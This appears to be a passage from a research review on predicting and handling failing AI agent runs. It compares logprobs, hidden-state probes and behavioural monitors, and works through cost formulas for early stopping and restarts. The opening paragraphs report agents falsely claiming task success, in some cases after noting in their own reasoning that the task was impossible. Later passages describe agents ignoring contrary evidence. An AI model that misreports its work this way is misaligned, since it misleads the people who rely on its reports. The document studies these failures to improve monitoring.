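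Some of these false claims followed from the agent's instructions. An earlier stage of the system checked whether each task was possible, and the prompt required the agent to accept the verdict. That stage approved seven impossible tasks. On four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then accepted the verdict. A false claim can therefore be a likely continuation of the text even when the text contains evidence against it.

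To test logprobs directly, Kumar and colleagues ran the same tasks with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open-weight agent, on their own hardware. Of its 214 claims of success, 118 were false. The best of several logprob summaries separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.687. The margin of error is about 0.07, so the logprobs did carry some information. However, choosing the best summary makes the figure slightly optimistic, and several signals based only on the agent's behaviour did better.

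Kumar and colleagues report that logprobs predicted the main agent's failures no better than run length did. They give no AUROC for this result, and they had full access to token probabilities only for the smaller agent.

CURA monitors an agent's screenshots, actions, reasoning text and how much text it writes. It checks for phrases such as "different approach" and "going in circles", unusual delays and unexpected changes on the screen. The table shows how well some behavioural signals predicted task failure, which is different from predicting whether a claim of completion is true.

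| Signal | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Main agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens written | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Number of steps | 0.808 | 0.702 |
| Unexpected screen changes | 0.696 | 0.741 |
| CURA's combined score | 0.768 | 0.828 |

The combined score was not clearly better than the token count for the main agent (*p* = 0.10), and it was worse for the smaller agent. Run length may therefore explain much of the success of behavioural monitoring here. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a long run could also be a sign of a hard task.

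Monitoring an agent's behaviour also misses some failures. With false alarms limited to 10%, CURA detected 42% of the main agent's failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but two of nine in the web browser and none of the five in the media player and word processor. The failed runs it missed usually ended quickly, without repetition, and with the agent confidently claiming success. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding a separate check when the agent claims to have finished. That check would need to be more reliable than the language model they had judge from a single screenshot whether something had gone wrong, which had an AUROC of 0.497, about the same as chance.

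A confidence score may be more useful than a bare claim of success, since stated confidence was the best signal in finished runs on Li and colleagues' research questions. Kumar and colleagues did not test confidence scores.

### Settled but wrong

Running an agent several times can show whether its behaviour is stable, but an agent can make the same mistake every time. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested whether stability is visible in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and recorded the hidden state at the last token the agent wrote in each step. They then compared these states across runs of the same question using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

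Questions whose runs had more similar hidden states at step 4 had less variation in the number of steps per run (correlation −0.35). But similarity didn't distinguish right answers from consistently wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly, and 0.932 on 21 others where the agent was usually wrong but kept giving the same answer. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.28).

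The similarity of the hidden states also didn't predict whether the runs would agree on an answer (correlation −0.13). It therefore shows whether runs have settled into a similar course, but not whether the agent has settled on an answer. Even the similar course may mostly reflect what the agent read. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation better than the hidden states did (correlation −0.63), and the hidden states had no clear additional predictive value after accounting for the text.

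Mehta and Datta also trained probes to predict whether each run's answer was correct. The probes' AUROC was 0.34 to 0.56, which is close to chance or worse. A monitor that used three partial runs reached 0.81, but it predicted how much the runs would vary, not whether they would fail.

In a further experiment, the agent received a prompt to commit to a strategy at step 3. Its runs varied 28% less than with a filler prompt of the same length, but this added consistency did not make it more accurate. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither.

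### Token confidence in scientific work

Ríos-García and colleagues compared token confidence across different kinds of scientific work in a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, follow a known procedure. Others, such as working out a molecule's structure from measurements, require the agent to form and test hypotheses.

For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the mean logprob over all runs in each area was about −0.20 for the procedural tasks and −0.27 for structure identification, chemical analysis and planning a chemical synthesis. These correspond to geometric-mean probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76, so the model was somewhat less certain in the areas that demanded more reasoning.

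Agents were also harder to help in those areas. The researchers gave them part of an earlier successful run and let them continue from there. One or two steps from that run were enough to raise the success rate on a procedural task, which was to train a model to predict material properties. In the three less certain areas, agents improved only when they received almost the whole run.

These are averages for whole areas, so they show that token confidence falls on some kinds of hard task, but not that a low logprob identifies a failing run. Ríos-García and colleagues have published the token probabilities and ran many tasks 15 times, so their data might allow a test of this within individual tasks.

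Another result from the study shows why high confidence isn't evidence of careful work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning in a sample of runs, and human experts checked some of the labels. Agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 82% of procedural runs, compared with 60% of runs that required testing hypotheses, so this mistake was more common in the areas with a higher mean logprob. The comparison is loose because the labelled runs came from three models and the logprobs from only one. Ignoring evidence may also do less harm when the agent only has to follow a known procedure.

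In one run, an agent proposed a molecule, noticed that its predicted spectrum did not match the measured one, and submitted it anyway. In another, an agent setting up a simulation mistook a directory for a file. It encountered three errors without revising any of its six hypotheses.

### Hidden-state probes

A model computes its next-token probabilities from its final hidden state, so the hidden states may contain information about failure that a single token's logprob leaves out. Mammen and colleagues tested two ways to extract this information on the same command-line, database and Python runs they used to compare HTC with token probabilities.

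The Action Representation Probe (ARP) takes the hidden state at the end of each action except the final submission. It averages these states over the run, reduces the average to 64 numbers and uses a logistic model to predict success. Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD) measures how far the hidden states move as the agent goes from reading the task to reasoning, acting and receiving feedback. It also uses a logistic model, with 28 features that summarise these movements. The table shows the AUROC of each method.

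| Model | Tasks | Mean token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Command line | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| | Databases | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| | Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Command line | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| | Databases | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| | Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
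| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Command line | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| | Databases | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| | Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

ARP had the best AUROC in eight of the nine cases, and the other hidden-state method had the best in the ninth. The best hidden-state method beat the mean token probability by 0.14 to 0.33, but that baseline has only one input, and averaging can hide the few unlikely tokens. HTC is a fairer comparison because it also learns from many features, and the advantage over it was 0.03 to 0.14. Mammen and colleagues did not test the smallest logprobs in each step, so the table doesn't show how AgentStop's features would have compared.

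ARP uses every action in a run, so in this form it works only on finished runs. Ruan and colleagues designed their probes to stop runs early. They trained a separate logistic model for each of the first six rounds of interaction, using the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. They tested three small language models on TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

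In TextCraft, the probes' AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. AgentStop found no signal in the same model's logprobs, though it used different tasks. A model with uninformative logprobs may therefore still have informative hidden states.

Ruan and colleagues also compared the probes with a predictor that used the mean logprob of the agent's actions, the amount of text and the number of error messages, but no hidden states. Both methods had to let about 95% of successful runs finish. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, stopping runs with the probes saved 41.6% of tokens, compared with 9.9% for the simpler predictor. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the savings were 42.2% and 24.8%. Adding the simpler features to the probes gave no further benefit.

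### Probes may also be detecting hard tasks

Neither study shows that its probes can separate failed from successful attempts at the same task. Mammen and colleagues ran each task once per model. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, but calculated AUROC over all tasks together. They tested the probes on tasks outside the training data, but a probe could still learn what hard tasks have in common.

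In the coding runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, early probes were close to chance within tasks. The researchers also measured how well difficulty alone predicted outcomes in tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Their difficulty oracle, which here used only the outcomes of other attempts, had a pooled AUROC of 0.75 to 0.90 across 18 combinations of model, set-up and type of task, with a median of 0.855. That is about the same as the best first-round result in TextCraft. The TextCraft probes may therefore have detected only difficulty, but the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

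The rise from 0.59 to 0.90 in WebShop is harder to explain by the wording of the task, because the model had read the task before the first round. But search results can also show that a task is hard, and other attempts at the same task may return similar search results.

Logprobs have the same problem, so this objection is no reason to prefer them. Whatever the probes were detecting, they predicted outcomes better than the logprob baselines did on the same runs. That may be reason enough for a developer to use probes if they run each task once and can access the hidden states.

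### What logprobs still offer

Recording logprobs adds almost no overhead and needs no extra model call, but hidden states are much larger. In Mehta and Datta's experiment, the state of one layer at a single token contained 8,192 numbers. vLLM can save hidden states while it generates text, but Ruan and colleagues note that it writes them to shared storage and that one of its optimisations for long prompts must be turned off. They measured the tokens their method saved, but not the time or money. When a closed model returns neither hidden states nor logprobs, a second, open model can still score its actions.

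Logprobs also show which tokens were unlikely, while a probe of this kind gives one score for a whole step or run. Suppose an agent writes a command to open `config/settings_prod.yaml`, and the only unlikely token is `prod`. The software could check the file name against a listing of that directory before running the command. Many unlikely tokens are only choices of wording and don't need a check, but file names, dates and amounts are easy to pick out and often quick to verify.

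## Deciding what to do with a predicted failure

When a predictor flags a run, a developer can stop it, warn the agent or restart the task. A wrong prediction has different consequences for each response, so a predictor that is good enough for one may do harm when used for another.

### How AgentStop counts waste

Pham and colleagues define wasted energy as the energy used by failed runs. A failure that AgentStop ends early wastes only the energy it has used so far. But ending a run that would have succeeded turns it into a failure, so its energy becomes waste too. Let $E_i$ be the energy that run $i$ would use in total and $e_i$ the energy it has used when the predictor checks it. The waste without stopping ($W_0$) and with stopping ($W$) is

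$$W_0 = \sum_{\text{failures}} E_i, \qquad W = \sum_{\substack{\text{failures}\\ \text{not stopped}}} E_i + \sum_{\substack{\text{all runs}\\ \text{stopped}}} e_i + E_{\text{predictor}}$$

The reduction in waste is $1 - W/W_0$. The predictor's own energy, $E_{\text{predictor}}$, is negligible for AgentStop. A second measure, the utility drop, is the share of otherwise successful runs that the predictor stops.

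An invented example, with numbers similar to those for FRAMES, shows how the two measures work. Of 100 runs, 62 succeed, and 55 of those finish before step 5. Another 13 runs fail before step 5, using 160 mWh each. That leaves 32 runs still going at step 5, of which 7 will succeed and 25 will fail. Each of the 32 has used 250 mWh, and each of the 25 failures would use 450 mWh in total. If no runs are stopped, the failed runs waste 25 × 450 + 13 × 160 = 13,330 mWh.

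| Policy at step 5 | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Energy wasted | Reduction in waste | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let every run finish | 0 | 0 | 13,330 mWh | 0% | 0% |
| Stop runs at random (average result) | 10.7 | 3 | 11,937 mWh | 10% | 4.8% |
| Stop the runs a predictor flags | 16 | 3 | 10,880 mWh | 18% | 4.8% |
| Stop every run | 25 | 7 | 10,080 mWh | 24% | 11% |

The predictor in this example is weak. It stops 64% of the remaining runs that would have failed, but also 43% of those that would have succeeded, giving an AUROC of about 0.61 if its only outputs are "stop" and "continue". It is still worth using because most successful runs finish before it is first applied, and most of the remaining runs will fail.

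Stopping a failure saves $E - e$, and stopping a success adds $e$ to the waste. If a run's chance of failure is $p$, stopping it reduces the expected waste when $p(E - e) > (1 - p)e$, which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{e}{E}$$

In the example, stopping a run is worthwhile if its probability of failure is above 250/450, or 56%. Since 78% of the runs still going at step 5 will fail, even stopping runs at random reduces waste, but stopping too many can increase it. If a looser cutoff stopped two more failures and three more successes, it would save 400 mWh and waste 750 mWh. On FRAMES, Pham and colleagues found that stopping more runs at steps 4 and 5 eventually reduced the savings.

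The last row of the table is a plain step limit, which needs no predictor and saves the most energy, but the predictor keeps four more successful runs. A fair test therefore compares a predictor with step limits that lose the same number of successful runs.

### Savings on real runs

On FRAMES, AgentStop reduced waste by 22% when it checked runs after step 5, and accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.61. Pham and colleagues compared AgentStop with four other ways to save energy.

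| Method | Accuracy | Energy wasted | Reduction in waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B without stopping | 0.62 | 89.5 Wh | 0% |
| AgentStop after step 5 | 0.61 | 69.8 Wh | 22.0% |
| Instruction to reason concisely | 0.60 | 73.8 Wh | 17.5% |
| Tool that lets the agent give up | 0.58 | 74.2 Wh | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.40 | 72.0 Wh | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.21 | 65.6 Wh | 27.0% |

The smallest model wasted the least energy but answered only 21% of the questions correctly, so a reduction in waste means little unless accuracy is also reported. AgentStop cut waste by about 25% on SimpleQA at step 3 or 4, and by 18% to 19% on SWE-Bench Verified at step 5, while losing fewer than 5% of the successes on each benchmark.

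Pham and colleagues calculated these savings from recorded runs by working out what each run would have used if AgentStop had ended it. They plotted the trade-off by varying the threshold on the test runs, so a developer who has to fix a threshold in advance may save somewhat less.

The comparison on FRAMES does not include a plain step limit. Wang and colleagues included one in their later test on coding runs, where AgentStop did only slightly better than the step limit for Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the tokens saved for two other models when each method was allowed to stop at most 5% or 25% of successful runs.

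| Model | AgentStop, 5% limit | Step count, 5% limit | AgentStop, 25% limit | Step count, 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 10.9% | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.3% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

AgentStop had a clear advantage in only one of these four comparisons. This was a hard test, because Wang and colleagues apparently trained it only on Qwen3.6-27B's runs, not on runs by the two models in the table.

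A step limit can also lower the success rate. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested a limit that a quarter of Qwen3.6-27B's coding runs would normally have exceeded. It saved 13% to 21% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. When the agent submitted its current patch at the limit instead of giving up, the success rate fell by at most 4.3 points for the same saving. Some of the runs that a limit or predictor would end already contain a working solution, so submitting the unfinished work is an easy improvement.

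Agents can also decide when to stop. *BAGEN* (2026) ended runs as soon as the model predicted that it could not complete the task, which saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 points. This method doesn't require logprobs, so it also works with closed models.

### Choosing how many successes to risk

A developer can set the threshold by deciding what share of successful runs to protect from being stopped early. Protecting more of them saves fewer tokens. In Ruan and colleagues' strongest results, raising the required share from 90% to 95% reduced the token savings from 60.2% to 45.0% in TextCraft and from 54.9% to 41.5% in WebShop.

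The limit on wrongly stopped runs has to apply to whole runs rather than single checks. If each check wrongly stops 1% of good runs, 20 independent checks stop 18% of them. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest risk score that each successful run reaches at any check and sets the threshold so that at most 5% of these scores exceed it. Its monitor is a small language model that reads the last three steps of a coding run.

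A threshold set on one group of tasks may not work on another. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, Liang and colleagues' monitor ranked checks about equally well on two sets of coding tasks, SWE-Bench Verified (AUROC 0.622) and the costlier SWE-Bench Pro (AUROC 0.614). But the same threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. One likely reason is that successful runs on Pro were longer, so the monitor checked them more times.

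Liang and colleagues judge a monitor by the cost per success, which is all spending divided by the number of tasks solved. Let $g$ be the share of the agent's cost that stopping avoids, $m$ the monitor's cost as a share of the agent's original cost, and $r$ the share of successes lost. Then

$$\frac{\text{new cost per success}}{\text{old cost per success}} = \frac{1 - g + m}{1 - r}$$

Stopping runs early lowers the cost per success only if $g > m + r$, where $g$ is the fraction of the agent's cost avoided, $m$ is the monitoring cost as a fraction of the agent's cost, and $r$ is the fraction of successes lost. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.747, when it monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6. It avoided 16% of the agent's cost but added 45% in monitoring, so the cost per success rose by 35%. For GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-Bench Verified, the small monitor lowered the cost per success by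 4.5% while keeping 99% of successes. It stopped very few runs and caught only 5% of failures.

Logprobs make $m$ almost zero, which is their main advantage over a second model. By this formula, Wang and colleagues' results imply that AgentStop with Qwen3.6-27B reduces tokens per success by about 8% at the 5% limit and 16% at the 25% limit. The 25% limit scores better on this measure even though it loses a quarter of the successes. That could suit a team with many interchangeable tasks, but not a user who needs one particular bug fixed.

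### Solving more tasks with a fixed budget

The conclusion about early stopping changes when a developer has more tasks than compute and wants to solve as many as possible. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested early stopping under this goal by replaying recorded coding runs with a fixed token budget. A policy repeatedly chose a task and drew one of that task's recorded runs at random. The run's tokens were deducted from the budget, and if the run had succeeded, the task counted as solved and left the pool.

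Choosing tasks well made a large difference to how many were solved. With two million tokens and the runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, taking tasks in rotation solved 53. Favouring tasks with a high estimated success rate per token solved 162, close to the 173 solved by a policy given every task's true success rate. The estimates relied partly on another model's results on the same tasks and on recordings of the average number of tokens each task used, and a developer would have neither for entirely new tasks.

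Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then added early stopping, using Automata after five turns on 250 tasks attempted by Laguna-XS.2. The monitor reduced the average number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but every confidence interval included zero. Early stopping alone led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than task selection alone and was no better than rotation, even though the replay counted only the tokens a stopped run had already used.

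They also simulated monitors of varying quality to find how good one must be. Early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. These thresholds apply to particular recordings and budgets, and the replay did not include a logprob predictor.

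The two verdicts are compatible because they depend on different comparisons. Under AgentStop's measure, stopping a run in the worked example pays if its chance of success is below 44%, even if there is nothing else to do with the energy. Under a fixed budget, the tokens saved are worth only what they can achieve elsewhere. Let $q$ be the run's chance of success, $c$ the tokens it still needs, and $\lambda$ the number of tasks that each token would solve elsewhere. Stopping then pays if

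$$q < \lambda c$$

Suppose a run needs 20,000 more tokens to finish and has probability $q$ of succeeding. If other tasks take an average of 50,000 tokens per success, stopping the run and using its remaining tokens on them produces more successes on average when $q$ is below 40%. If they take 200,000 tokens per success, that threshold drops to 10%.

Recognising hard tasks can be enough to save energy, but it helps less under a fixed budget. A policy that chooses tasks by difficulty already takes difficulty into account, so a monitor has to add information about the particular run.

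A third goal is to reduce the computation needed for benchmarking. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run when it can confidently predict success or failure, and records the prediction as the result. This removed 13% to 26% of steps on three benchmarks and changed agents' success rates by one or two percentage points on average. A wrong prediction makes the benchmark less accurate, but no user loses an answer. Wrong predictions of success can also offset wrong predictions of failure in the overall success rate.

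### Interrupting a run

A monitor can try to correct a run instead of stopping it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts failure during a run, with an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks outside its training data. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the text. The table gives success rates without the critic and with the best of its four versions. ALFWorld simulates household tasks.

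| Agent's model | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Interrupting an agent can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the failure rate without the critic, $r$ the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes (the recovery rate), and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures (the disruption rate). The change in the success rate is

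$$\Delta = p\,r - (1 - p)\,d$$

so the critic helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r + d}$$

In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small gain, and the full test found one. If the failure rate were 40% and the other two rates stayed the same, the success rate would fall by 29 percentage points. The pilot's disruption rate is a rough estimate, because an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks.

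The AUROC of 0.94 may overstate how well the critic detects failing runs, because it comes from only 21 tasks and could partly reflect how hard those tasks are. But better prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a perfect critic, interrupting only runs that would fail, would raise success on HotpotQA by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would raise it by 7 to 11 points.

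The timing of interruptions mattered more than the accuracy of the predictions. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, often because the agent abandoned a right answer it already had. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a rule that allowed interruptions only after step 5 gave a success rate of 53%, about the same as the critic at its best threshold (54%). Both were below the 57% without any interruption.

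Wang and colleagues also found that intervening was riskier for stronger agents. They tested an existing system in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives a coding agent feedback during its run. The feedback raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%. But Zhao and colleagues' agents improved on command-line tasks when they saw a confidence score after every step. A developer therefore needs to test the agent with and without the intervention on the same tasks.

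### Restarting a task

Stopping alone can't raise the success rate, because its recovery rate is zero. A restart can, if a new attempt is more likely to succeed than the old one. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of restart, using their own monitor to stop runs. A cold restart keeps nothing from the old run. The other kind gives the agent the old run's code edits, which it can inspect, use or ignore.

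When the monitor was allowed to stop 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, a cold restart raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Offering the new run the stopped run's edits raised it to 71.8%. The cold restart gained so little because the monitor stopped about 39% of all runs, made up of 23% that would have failed and 16% that would have succeeded.

| | Cold restart | Restart with the old edits |
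|---|---|---|
| Stopped failures that then succeeded | 20.2% | 28.9% |
| Gain in success rate | +4.6 points | +6.6 points |
| Stopped successes that then failed | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Loss in success rate | −4.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Net change | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Most of the difference came from doing less damage to runs the monitor had stopped by mistake. The extra tokens matter too, because a restart with a fresh budget gets more compute than an ordinary run. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) uses a stricter test in which both attempts share one token limit. If the limit is 50,000 and the monitor stops a run at 20,000, the new attempt must finish within the remaining 30,000.

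A developer can also wait for the agent to finish before deciding. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods on long research tasks, both based on the agent's stated confidence. One made the agent pause and reconsider its plan whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90% and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar average number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks tested.

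This fits with the rule's flags being more reliable in finished runs. At the 90% threshold, 88% of the finished runs it flagged had failed. Of the runs it flagged halfway through, 64% were failures, close to the 62% rate among all runs at that point. Waiting also gives an agent a chance to recover by switching to another line of search. But the two methods differ in what they do, not only in timing, so timing may not explain the whole advantage. In finished runs, the lowest logprob was a weaker signal than stated confidence, and Li and colleagues did not test restarts based on the lowest logprob.

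Pham and colleagues suggest other uses for a stopped run, such as passing its reasoning to a cheaper or specialised model, or combining partial solutions from several attempts. They did not test these with AgentStop.

### Matching the decision to the evidence

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Stop a run to save energy when the agent tries each task once | Less waste than a step limit that loses the same share of successes. Pooled AUROC is relevant, because detecting hard tasks is enough. |
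| Choose which tasks to attempt | Estimates of each task's difficulty and cost, tested on new tasks. No data from the current run are necessary. |
| Stop a run to spend its tokens on other tasks | More tasks solved than by choosing tasks well without stopping. This requires a high within-task AUROC, about 0.84 to 0.93 in one replay. |
| Warn the agent or undo its last action | Recovery and disruption rates from a pilot with the same agent, tasks and type of intervention. |
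| Stop a run and restart the task | A within-task signal, and a higher success rate than continuing when both options have the same total budget. |
| Restart after a finished answer | AUROC and error rates on finished runs, and a higher success rate per token than a single attempt. |
| Send finished work to a person | A good ranking of finished runs. Weighing the cost of review against the cost of an error also requires calibrated probabilities. |
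| End benchmark runs early | Small changes in each agent's score and in the ranking of agents, including agents outside the training data. |
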